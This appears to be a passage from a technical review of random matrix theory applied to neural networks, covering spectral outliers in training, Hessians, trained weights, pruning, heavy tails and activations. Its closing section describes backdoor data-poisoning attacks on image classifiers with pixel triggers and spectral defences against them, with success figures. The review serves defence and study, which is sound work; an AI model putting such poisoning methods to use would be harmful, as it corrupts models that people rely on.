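The escape time has a simple formula in a linear model that Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve. A student matrix W learns to copy a teacher matrix uvᵀ of rank one and strength 1, using unlimited noiseless data. Each gradient step with step size ε replaces W by (1 − ε)W + εuvᵀ. After t steps,

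W = (1 − ε)ᵗW₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]uvᵀ

The spike is independent of W₀, so the Gaussian theorem applies exactly. If the starting entries have variance σ²/q and the matrix has aspect ratio c, an outlier exists when

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ > σc^(1/4) · (1 − ε)ᵗ

for ε below 1. With a square matrix, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the outlier appears at step 7. With starting weights three times as large, it appears at step 14.

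At ε = 1 the student reaches the teacher in one step. Larger steps overshoot, and the leftover noise grows again. For a square matrix with σ = 3, a single step produces an outlier only if ε is between 0.75 and 1.5. Training diverges above ε = 2.

Park and colleagues used these conditions to map trainability as a function of step size and the scale of the starting weights. They also simulated nonlinear networks, stochastic gradient descent and deep networks on real datasets. The regions of good and bad test loss kept the same general layout, although the formula holds only for the linear model.

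In this model the bulk shrinks to zero, whereas in the CIFAR-10 networks it did not move. The student here has as many outputs as rows, so training has to remove the random starting values from every row. This is another case where having many outputs changes the whole spectrum. Because the data contain no noise, an outlier that has left the bulk stays outside it for any ε below 1.

### Outliers that disappear again

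Noise in the labels can push an outlier back into the bulk. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a linear model that learns a d × d teacher matrix θvvᵀ from n noisy examples. The model is trained for a time t by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Each direction of the input learns at its own speed. In a direction where the data matrix has singular value λ, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λ²t) of the signal by time t. It has also absorbed label noise in proportion to (1 − exp(−λ²t))/λ. Where the inputs vary little, λ is small, so learning is slow and the noise it eventually absorbs is large. For a fast direction with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.1:

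| Time | Signal learned, fast | Signal learned, slow | Noise absorbed, fast | Noise absorbed, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 |

By time 10, training has learned the part of the teacher that lies along the fast directions, and the slow directions contain no more noise than the fast ones. By time 1,000, the slow directions contain most of the noise.

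Coeurdoux and colleagues compute the spectrum of A + Aᵀ, where A is the learned matrix. They chose this sum because its noise has a solvable form, with a different variance for each pair of fast and slow directions. If all directions learn at the same speed with λ = 1, the detection threshold θ_c satisfies

θ_c² = 1/(eᵗ − 1)² + d/(2n)

This threshold only falls with time, so an outlier that has appeared never disappears. With half of the directions fast, half slow (λ = 0.1) and n = d, however, the threshold first falls to 1.69 and then rises. In the limit of infinite time, the equations give a threshold of about 6.6.

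A teacher of strength 1 never produces an outlier, while a teacher of strength 10 produces one that remains. At strength 6, theory and simulations with d = 500 both show an outlier that appears and later vanishes into the bulk. While this outlier exists, its eigenvector has a positive alignment with v, which rises to a peak and then falls back to zero. The best time to stop training is at this peak. The signal is much harder to find with fewer examples, and at n = d/100 the lowest threshold for the teacher's strength is about 41.

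The division into these three cases is a conjecture, because it requires the threshold either to fall steadily or to have a single minimum over time. In the curves that Coeurdoux and colleagues computed, the threshold falls steadily when all directions learn at the same speed and has a single minimum when half of them are slow. They also simulated inputs whose singular values followed a power law between 0.1 and 5, which gives a continuous range of learning speeds. Signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible for a limited time, while a signal of strength 10 stayed visible.

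They then trained two nonlinear models on the same kind of data, with 500 dimensions, 500 examples and a teacher of strength 15. To decide what counted as an outlier, they also trained each model on labels without signal and compared the extreme eigenvalues of the two runs at the same point in training. This is a better reference than the initial bulk, because the bulk widens during training.

In a two-layer tanh network, outliers left the bulk of both weight matrices at about time 0.5 and had returned to it by time 20. At time 7, the alignments with the teacher were 0.34 and 0.38. Such alignments can't go much above one half, because a layer inside a network learns a term abᵀ in which only one of the two vectors points along the teacher, and adding the transpose mixes a and b equally.

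The other model was a single attention layer, which transformers use to combine information across tokens. It has three weight matrices, called query, key and value. The value matrix behaved like the tanh network, with outliers between times 2 and 50 and an alignment of 0.47 at time 10. The query matrix had a weaker alignment of 0.23 that decayed slowly. The key matrix also developed outliers, but their alignment with the teacher was no better than chance. Even with a noise reference from the same training process, an outlier can show that something has changed when the network hasn't found the signal.

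### Outliers in the curvature of the loss

In all the models so far, the gradient points at least partly towards the signal from the start, but for some targets it doesn't. In phase retrieval, the label (β·x)² is the same for β and −β, so the gradient at a random starting point carries almost no information about β. Training then has to rely on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The loss curves downwards along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, so small movements in that direction grow.

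For a single neuron, the Hessian has the form Σᵢ Fᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, a sample covariance matrix in which each example i has a weight Fᵢ that depends on its label and the network's output. Examples with a large (β·x)² have large labels, and their Fᵢ tends to be lower or negative. This makes the curvature along β lower than in other directions, and with enough examples it produces an outlier below the bulk. If Fᵢ were unrelated to β, all directions would be equivalent and there would be only a bulk.

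In *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari, Jiaoyang Huang and Aukosh Jagannath proved that the weights align with outlier eigenvectors as these emerge during training. Their proof covers mixtures of Gaussian classes, with one fresh example per step. Coeurdoux and colleagues cite this work as an example of a dynamical BBP transition in a Hessian. They also point to the reverse transition in phase retrieval, where the Hessian loses an outlier during gradient descent.

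### The Hessian at the starting point

In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) calculate when the Hessian of a randomly initialised network already has an informative outlier. A teacher network with p* neurons generates the labels, and a student network with p neurons learns them. Both have two layers and quadratic activations. Phase retrieval is the case p = p* = 1. The loss is a squared error divided by a + y, where y is the label and the positive constant a keeps the lower edge of the spectrum sharp enough to analyse.

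The control parameter is the number of examples per input dimension, and extra student neurons generally lower its critical value. As p grows with p* fixed, the critical value approaches p*/2, or one example for every two dimensions in phase retrieval. This equals the threshold of the best known spectral method, which estimates β with the top eigenvector of a weighted covariance matrix.

The weights Fᵢ explain the agreement. In a student with one neuron, Fᵢ contains the neuron's own random response to the example, which adds noise. In a wide student, the output averages the squared responses of many randomly initialized neurons, so it is close to 1. The weight in each neuron's block of the Hessian then becomes proportional to (1 − y)/(a + y), which depends only on the label.

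In a few settings, however, more neurons slightly raise the critical number. The transition can also become discontinuous as p grows, because the density of eigenvalues can vanish exponentially fast near the edge. Bocchi and colleagues studied such transitions for symmetric matrices. As in their case, networks of ordinary size find the signal with fewer examples than the limit requires, which usually makes up for the small increases.

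These thresholds come from field-theory calculations, which Annesi and colleagues compare with simulations. The thresholds describe only random starting points, but training moves the weights away from them. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) extends the condition for phase retrieval to other points, such as saddles or critical points with a given loss, and to weights that already overlap with β.

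### The Hessian after a first phase of training

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, track the Hessian during gradient descent. They study two-layer networks with a fixed number of neurons and a fixed output layer, as n and d grow with n/d = δ. The target may depend on several directions, which they divide into an easy and a hard subspace.

For a target with one direction z = β·x, the direction is easy if some function T of the label makes the average of T(y)z non-zero. The target z³ − 3z is easy in this sense even though the average of yz is zero. This fits Moniri and Hassani's finding that a second step on the same batch can learn it. For an even function such as z², no T works, so the direction is hard. If the target is a symmetric function of two projections z₁ and z₂, the direction of z₁ + z₂ is easy and the direction of z₁ − z₂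 is hard.

Gradient descent can learn the easy directions in a number of steps that stays fixed as n and d grow. Montanari and Wang prove that it can't learn the hard directions in any such fixed number of steps. But if δ is above a threshold δ_NN(t), the Hessian at time t has negative outliers whose eigenvectors align with the hard subspace. They predict that the network learns the hard directions when δ is above δ_NN, the limit of this threshold as t grows.

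For phase retrieval with one GeLU neuron and a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than a squared error for large mistakes, δ_NN is about 6.0. In training experiments with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, a run counted as a success if the cosine between the learned and true directions exceeded 1/2. From a random start, the success rate rose near the predicted threshold. From the best spectral starting point, the neuron needed about a fifth as many examples.

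| Phase retrieval from random weights or labels alone | Critical examples per dimension | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best known spectral method | 0.5 | Theorem |
| Hessian at the start, very wide quadratic student (Annesi and colleagues) | 0.5 | Field-theory calculation |
| Hessian after the first phase, one GeLU neuron (Montanari and Wang) | 6.0 | Theorem for the outlier, simulations for learning |

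The two Hessian thresholds come from different networks and losses, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of training. Montanari and Wang attribute the factor-of-12 gap between their neuron and the spectral method to the weights on the examples. The spectral method uses the best weights, while the Hessian uses the weights that the loss and activation produce.

The outlier also helps explain grokking, in which the test error stays high long after the training error has fallen and then drops abruptly. In 5,000 dimensions, a random starting vector typically has a cosine of only 0.014 with β, and this cosine has to grow about 35-fold to reach 1/2. Growth along a direction of negative curvature is exponential, so the delay scales as log d divided by the size of the negative curvature. Just above the threshold, the outlier has barely separated from the bulk, so the delay is long. In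 a single run with d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value. The neuron later aligned with β, and the gap between the two losses then closed.

Montanari and Wang prove their result about the outlier for a fixed number of training steps, using a rigorous version of dynamical mean-field theory. The proof does not cover the point at which the network begins to learn a hard direction, because reaching it takes a time that grows with log d. The claim that the outlier then drives the learning is a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and good numerical evidence.

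## Measurements on the weight matrices of trained networks

The theorems and calculations above assume that the noise is known, and usually the signal too, but for a trained network we have only the final weight matrix.

To separate signal from noise in trained weights, researchers usually fit a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to the singular values and count everything beyond its edge as signal. If the weights are convolutional, they first reshape them into matrices, as Lauditi and colleagues did. They then check the split by setting some singular values to zero, rebuilding the matrix from the rest and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

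### Fitting the bulk

If the noise entries have variance σ²/q, the bulk ends at σ(1 + √c), so fitting it means estimating σ. The variance of all the entries overestimates the noise variance because the entries also contain signal. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two other ways to estimate σ. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve and adjusts σ until the Marchenko–Pastur density matches the sum of the curves. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) leaves out the largest and smallest 20% of the squared singular values and picks the σ for which the rest best match the Marchenko–Pastur quantiles.

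The largest singular value of pure noise varies slightly between draws, so Nishikawa and colleagues also raise the edge by a small margin. Pure noise would exceed the raised edge about 10% of the time. For a 512 × 512 matrix with σ = 1, the margin moves the edge only from 2 to 2.004. A 1% error in σ moves it by 0.02, so the accuracy of the σ estimate matters much more than the margin.

The bulk of singular values in trained weight matrices often doesn't strictly follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, therefore set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and σ as separate parameters. The extra freedom improves the fit but makes a good fit weaker evidence that the bulk is noise.

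### Running the theorem backwards

After dividing the singular values by σ, an outlier s comes from a spike whose strength satisfies s² = θ² + 1 + c + c/θ². Multiplying by θ² gives a quadratic equation in θ². Its larger root is the one above the detection threshold:

θ² = [s² − 1 − c + √((s² − 1 − c)² − 4c)]/2

An outlier at 2.5 in a square matrix, for example, implies a spike of strength 2. The Gaussian formulas then give 0.75 for both alignments, even though the true directions are unknown. These estimates may be wrong if the matrix doesn't fit the model, which assumes a few spikes independent of the noise.

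### Outliers that are not worth keeping

An outlier can come from a real spike, and keeping it can still make the estimate of the signal worse. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived the cutoff that minimizes the squared error of the recovered signal when the noise level is known.

For a square matrix with σ = 1, the outlier is at s = θ + 1/θ and both alignments are 1 − 1/θ². Keeping the observed piece sûv̂ᵀ as an estimate of θuvᵀ gives a squared error of

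s² + θ² − 2sθ(1 − 1/θ²) = 2 + 3/θ²

Dropping the piece gives an error of θ², so keeping it is better only if θ² is greater than 3, which puts the outlier above √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3 ≈ 2.31. For outliers between the edge at 2 and this cut-off, keeping the piece increases the error because the observed singular vectors are too inaccurate and the observed singular value is too large.

Keeping the singular vectors and shrinking the singular value is better than either option. The error is smallest, at 2 − 1/θ², when the singular value is shrunk to θ − 1/θ.

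| Strength θ | Outlier | Error if kept | Error if dropped | Error if shrunk to θ − 1/θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 4.08 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 3.33 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 9.00 | 1.89 |

Gavish and Donoho also give the cut-off for other matrix shapes. At c = 0.25 it is 1.76, and the edge is 1.5. They prove that cutting close to the edge is asymptotically inadmissible, meaning that another rule does at least as well for every signal and better for some.

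Their criterion is the error in the matrix. But a network's accuracy depends on how later layers use each direction, so a piece that increases the matrix error can still improve accuracy.

### Tests on image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10. After training, most singular values still lay in a bulk much like the initial one, but a few larger ones had appeared. They also ran two tests that don't depend on the shape of the bulk.

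One test compares the gaps between neighbouring singular values, rescaled to an average of 1, with those of random matrices. Singular values of random matrices repel one another, so very small gaps are rare, and the gaps follow the density (πx/2)·exp(−πx²/4). The gaps in the trained weights agreed with this law in every layer tested, including layers of AlexNet and VGG networks trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. However, adding even a little independent noise to a structured matrix also produces such gaps, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the bulk has no structure.

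The other test checks whether the entries of each singular vector look like independent Gaussian numbers, as they should if the vector is random. Most vectors passed, and the failures were mainly among those with the largest singular values.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, then removed singular values from one layer of a small convolutional network, starting with the smallest. Training accuracy held until about 90% of the values were gone. When all the training labels were random, training accuracy dropped sharply after about 30% of the values were removed. So the network had stored the memorised labels in the middle of the spectrum, although the singular vectors there had passed the randomness test. The bulk did not help the network classify new images.

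If the middle of the spectrum contains memorised label errors, removing it should help. Staats and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with some labels shuffled, removed small singular values, and moved each outlier down to the θ given by the inverse formula. (The formula printed in their paper lacks a factor of 1/2 under the outer root, so it would move a value of 2.5 up.) In a square matrix, moving an outlier to θ gives a squared error of exactly 2, which is less than the error from leaving it alone but more than the error from shrinking it to θ − 1/θ.

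With 40% of the labels shuffled, removal alone improved test accuracy by up to 2.5%. Removal and shifting together gave up to 6% across the label-noise levels they tried. There are three reasons for caution:

- Staats and colleagues chose how many values to remove in each layer by checking accuracy on 2,000 held-out images, so the fitted edge did not decide the cut.
- Networks trained far past the point of fitting the data did not improve at all. They attribute this to signal and noise mixing in the spectrum.
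- A pretrained VGG19 gained 0.3% on the held-out images and nothing on the test images.

Nishikawa and colleagues tested whether the choice of fitting method matters by training three kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, BEMA found 226 outliers and Gaussian broadening found 260. The average predicted alignment, weighted by distance from the edge, was 0.97 for both. For a LeNet network, keeping only the outliers in every layer gave 76.3% accuracy with either method. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, both methods found exactly ten outliers on each dataset, the same as the number of classes. This fits the calculations for deep linear networks, in which about as many outliers emerge as there are outputs.

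They also propose using the average alignment to choose how many singular values to keep. As they kept more, the average alignment correlated with test accuracy at 0.85 to 0.93. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because two quantities that both rise as more values are kept will correlate strongly even if neither explains the other.

### Attention matrices

Each attention layer in a full transformer has query, key, value and output matrices. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) split these matrices into bulk and outliers in 11 pretrained models.

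Removing all 112,458 outliers from Mistral-7B brought the model close to guessing on three multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 26.9%, and guessing gives 25%. A second experiment removed randomly chosen singular values below the edge in two LLaMA models. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the same number of these values as there were outliers lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 71.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and from 45.8% to 32.9% on MMLU. These comparisons use different models, so they don't measure the relative importance of outliers and bulk in any one network.

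The cut is probably too low as well. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + q/p. For a square matrix of pure Gaussian noise, this estimate is only a third of the true variance. With the standard formula for the edge, the cut falls at 1.14 instead of 2. About 31% of the singular values of pure noise would count as outliers and make up 72% of the sum of squares. For the value matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, the reported figures are 34% and 79%. Many of the removed "outliers" are therefore probably the upper part of an ordinary bulk. The experiment still shows that the top third of the spectrum matters a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence about the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

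The results differed for the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which are rectangular (1,024 by 4,096) because groups of query heads share value heads. Removing 7,013 singular values below the edge, about 219 per layer, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%, so the bulk is not always dispensable. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell only from 81.2% to 77.9%.

### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting weights to zero, so it is a practical test of whether the fitted edge identifies removable parts. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025) began by assuming that singular values below the edge are likely to be noise. In their vision transformer, an average of 88.55% of each matrix's singular values lay below the edge. But removing small singular values significantly degraded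 the network, so they dropped that step and kept others that set small entries of the weights and singular vectors to zero.

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, make more limited use of the bulk fit, to guide how heavily they prune each layer. A further step restores the weights that turn out to be most useful. They compare this method with two simpler ones on a vision transformer that classifies 85.11% of ImageNet images correctly before pruning, and give all three methods the same short retraining.

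| Weights removed | Remove the smallest weights | Prune the part below the edge directly | Use the fit as a budget, then restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.87% | 84.97% | 84.76% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% |

The spectrum contains useful information, since both methods that use it do better than removing the smallest weights once half the network has been removed. However, most of the gain at 70% removal comes from restoring weights, which corrects the initial split. The fit also varied widely between layers of this network. In one layer, the fitted bulk covered 99.73% of the spectrum with almost no error, while in another it covered 73% and fitted poorly.

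### Random weights that a network uses

Treating the bulk as noise is a modelling choice, and researchers often say so. Berlyand and colleagues describe the decomposition into noise and signal as a modelling device and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. Dewage and colleagues call their split a proxy. Thamm and colleagues give an example in which random-looking weights contain everything there is to learn. If a student network learns to copy a teacher network with random weights, a perfect student's weights pass every test of randomness.

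A network can also depend on weights that training never changed. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-10, with the first two layers of one copy frozen at their random starting values. The fully trained copy reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then removed singular values from those two layers in both copies until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained copy kept 50% accuracy, while the partly frozen one fell to chance.

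The frozen weights were pure noise, but the later layers had learned to use the particular features this noise produced, as happens in a random-feature model. A removal experiment therefore tests whether the rest of the network relies on a component, not whether that component was learned.

### Heavy tails

The three-step procedure assumes that the bulk has an edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the spectra of many large networks have no such edge. They sorted trained weight spectra into "5+1" phases. In the first, the whole spectrum is random-like. In the second, singular values start to bleed out of the bulk, and in the third they form separate spikes. In the fourth, the edge of the bulk decays, and in the fifth the spectrum is heavy-tailed, with a density that falls off like a power law. The extra phase is rank collapse,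 in which many singular values drop to nearly zero. They found bulks with spikes mainly in smaller and older networks.

A power law has the form λ^(−α), where λ is a squared singular value and a smaller α means a heavier tail. *HTMuon* (2026) summarises the evidence that better-trained models tend to have heavier tails, and uses this idea to design an optimiser. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), the successor to Martin and Mahoney's work, proposes α = 2 as the ideal value and as a boundary between generalisation and overfitting. Its theory combines statistical physics with heuristic assumptions and fits to data. If the theory is right, α can be used to measure how well a layer has learned, without access to training or test data, and counting outliers misses most of what the layer has learned.

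Thamm and colleagues dispute that the tail follows a power law. A power law has the same exponent everywhere along its tail, so they used the Hill estimator to estimate the exponent at different points and looked for a range where it stayed constant. Most of the networks they studied had no such range, and significance tests of power-law fits gave the same result. They object to earlier fits of the density because many curves look straight on a logarithmic plot over a short range.

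Proponents of heavy tails have since weakened their claim. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) allows for power laws multiplied by a slow exponential decay, exp(−βλ), which can describe weight spectra better than pure power laws. The local exponent is then α + βλ, which rises along the tail, so a Hill plot would not be flat. This would make the two sets of measurements compatible, but a single exponent would no longer describe the whole tail.

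A heavy tail can also come entirely from the signal, so it doesn't prove that the noise is unusual. Forner and colleagues derive the spectrum for such a case, in which the noise is ordinary Gaussian noise and the signal has many singular values that follow a power law. A heavy tail does rule out a signal made of a small, fixed number of spikes of similar strength, and the reshaped bulks in language-model training also suggest that the signal is not of this kind. Nishikawa and colleagues ran their threshold tests only on types of network for which Thamm and colleagues had rejected heavy tails, so their good results may not carry over to larger models.

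### Small singular values

Another objection concerns the smallest singular values, which the three-step procedure always discards. In 2024, Staats and colleagues, whose group had found these values useless in image classifiers, examined the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In several types of matrix, singular values lay both above and below the fitted bulk. The singular vectors for these outliers overlapped with the main directions of the activations entering the layer, while most of those for values inside the bulk did not.

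In one experiment on the language model Pythia, the singular values of each matrix were divided into ten equal groups by size, and one group at a time was removed from all matrices of one type. The damage was measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity greatly. In the feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle did.

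Chapon and colleagues proved, for complex Gaussian noise, that independent spikes cannot produce singular values below the bulk. Training must therefore have produced these values by reducing something already in the random weights. For example, a noise matrix with c = 0.25 has a bulk from 0.5 to 1.5. If training halves the matrix's response along one direction on the shorter side, Baik and Silverstein's formulas give a singular value of 0.41, just below the bulk.

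In a square matrix the bulk reaches down to zero, so lowering a singular value cannot make it an outlier below the bulk. Staats and colleagues give a similar explanation for why small singular values matter mainly in rectangular matrices. Shape cannot be the full explanation, though, because the fully connected image classifiers in their 2022 paper also had rectangular layers.

Removing small singular values can affect accuracy differently before and after fine-tuning. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports this for BERT fine-tuned on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The newer version of the paper, from 2025, reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

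This helps to reconcile earlier results that seemed to conflict. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hsu and colleagues, in which removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge sentence similarity hurt performance as much as removing the second-largest tenth. Sharma and colleagues, who did no extra fine-tuning before testing, found that removing small singular values could improve performance. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) suggests that such gains may come from suppressing distractors and competing associations, which does not mean that reasoning depends only on the large values.

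Staats and colleagues warn that pruning a model after alignment training could erase some of that training. They did not test this on an aligned model, but the BoolQ result makes it plausible.

### Outliers in shuffled weights

Randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix removes any pattern across its rows and columns, so a shuffled copy can serve as a noise reference made from the trained weights. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, found that shuffled copies sometimes have outlying singular values too, and that these appear when a network overfits.

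A few very large weights can produce outlying singular values that remain after the matrix's entries are shuffled. A single entry of size θ is a spike concentrated in one row and one column. The usual Gaussian threshold for such a spike, c^(1/4), equals (pq)^(1/4) standard deviations of the noise. For a 200 × 200 matrix that is about 14 standard deviations, far larger than any entry Gaussian noise produces. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also attributes these outliers to unusually large weights, which act as rank-one spikes and are moved but not removed by shuffling.

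Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for up to ten million steps. Its test accuracy rose late, as in other cases of grokking, but fell again with further training while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. In the first layer, the shuffled weights had no outliers before the network generalised or at its best test accuracy, but had nine after test accuracy had fallen. Two small transformers followed the same pattern. The early phase is a good control because test accuracy was also poor then, but there were no outliers.

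Prakash and Martin then checked simpler explanations. Across all layers of the collapsed network, shuffled copies had 38.2 outliers on average. Subtracting each layer's mean weight left 36.4, so a constant shift in the weights was not the cause. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each outlier, left 22.8. They conclude that single large weights do not fully explain the outliers. But shuffling a matrix preserves only the values of its entries, so the remaining outliers must also come from those values, probably from large weights that were not set to zero.

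Some of these outliers are harmless, and some help. To find the harmful ones, Prakash and Martin removed each outlier from the shuffled matrix, put the entries back in their original positions and measured how much the network's outputs changed on random inputs. Outliers that changed the outputs more tended to reduce test accuracy more, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in the three networks.

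They also continued to train the collapsed network while removing the outliers. Test accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.5%, compared with 50.8% for ordinary training and 58.9% when they removed the largest weights instead. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without spectral analysis.

Prakash and Martin found such outliers in the shuffled weights of OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, sometimes in large numbers. They have not yet tested whether these outliers make the models generalise worse.

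## Measurements on the activations of trained networks

Outliers are easier to check in an activation matrix than in a weight matrix because each row of activations belongs to an example, and an experimenter may know which examples mention a concept or which ones an attacker has altered. This gives the true left vector, so the experimenter can test whether an outlier represents what it appears to.

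Researchers often apply principal component analysis (PCA) to one layer's activations. They subtract the mean activation and treat the top right singular vector, called the first principal component, as a meaningful direction. They use it to find poisoned training examples, to read concepts such as truth from a language model's activations, and to steer models by adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

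### How large a shift has to be

The Gaussian formulas give a rough idea of when this practice should work. The numbers in this subsection are calculations, not experimental findings.

Take n examples with d activations each, and suppose that every activation has independent noise with standard deviation s. A fraction ε of the examples, such as those that mention a concept, also has a shift of length Δ in one fixed direction. Subtracting the mean leaves the shifted examples with (1 − ε) of the shift and the others with −ε of it. The shift is then a rank-one term with singular value

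Δ√(nε(1 − ε))

If n ≤ d, dividing the matrix by s√d gives the noise a variance of 1/q, with c = n/d and

θ² = (Δ²/s²) · ε(1 − ε) · n/d

The condition θ² > √c then becomes

(Δ²/s²) · ε(1 − ε) > √(d/n)

The same condition holds when n > d. For d = 4,096, the smallest detectable shifts are:

| Share of examples shifted | 1,024 examples | 16,384 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8s | 1.4s |
| 5% | 6.5s | 3.2s |
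| 1% | 14.2s | 7.1s |

Detecting a shift half as long takes 16 times as many examples.

With 1,024 examples in two equal groups and Δ = 4s, θ is 1 and c is 0.25. As in the earlier example, the left alignment, with the group labels, is 0.60. The right alignment, with the direction of the shift, is 0.375, so the estimated direction lies about 52 degrees from the true one.

An error of this size has a limited effect on reading a concept. Splitting the examples by the sign of their scores would put about 89% of them in the right group, compared with 98% for the true direction, and the estimated direction would do equally well on new examples. Steering is more sensitive to the error, because 62.5% of the squared length of the added vector is noise.

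If the labels are available, subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives a better estimate, with an alignment of 0.50 with the true direction in the same example. At Δ = 2.8s, where the principal component is only starting to carry information, the difference in means still has an alignment of 0.33. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper that applies the theorem to covariances between inputs and outputs, also cautions that an uninformative singular vector does not imply that every estimator fails.

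### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, someone adds altered examples to a training set so that the trained model misbehaves when an input contains a trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed looking for these examples in the activations. They took images from one class of CIFAR-10, whose training set has 5,000 images per class, put a small mark on them, such as a coloured pixel, and added them to the data with another class's label.

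One defence against data poisoning trains a network on the poisoned data and computes the top singular vector of the centred activations for each class. It removes the examples with the largest squared projections onto that vector, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and then retrains the network. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, the defence removed all of them, and the share of marked cars that the network classified as cats fell from 92% to 0%. The same method did not work when applied directly to the pixels.

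Tran and colleagues also proved that if no direction has a variance above σ² within either group, a shift with Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε is enough for the method to separate nearly all poisoned examples from nearly all clean ones. This requires more than an outlying singular value, because the individual examples must also be separable.

In their statistics for the bird class, adding poisoned planes moved the class mean by 6.2. If there were 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the shift Δ was about 68 and its singular value about 1,450. The observed top singular value was 1,613, compared with 1,194 for the clean birds alone. With that much variation among the clean birds, the condition would require a shift of at least 137. The method can therefore work when the shift is much smaller than the guarantee requires, which is unsurprising since Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

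The clean birds' top singular value of 1,194 is the more serious problem for the uniform-noise formula. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of network, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. Its plots show activation vectors with lengths of roughly 40 to 100, while the mean vector for birds has a length of 79. The noise per coordinate can therefore hardly exceed 1, and uniform noise of that size would have a bulk edge near 130, about one-ninth of the observed value.

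For 500 poisoned images, the uniform formula gives a detection threshold of about Δ = 3, but a shift would need a length of about 56 to match the strongest pattern in the clean bird images. A spike can therefore lie far outside the predicted bulk without being the largest singular value.

Hayase and colleagues tested the defence with fewer poisoned images and other triggers. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that the retrained network assigned to the attacker's class.

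| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No defence | Top singular vector | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Two different pixels, 500 in total | 98.7 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| Periodic pattern, 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

With 125 poisoned images, the older defence made the attack stronger, because it removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. The defence also failed when the attack used two triggers, although the total number of poisoned images was the same as in the first row. Splitting the poisoned images into two groups probably replaces one strong spike with two weaker ones.

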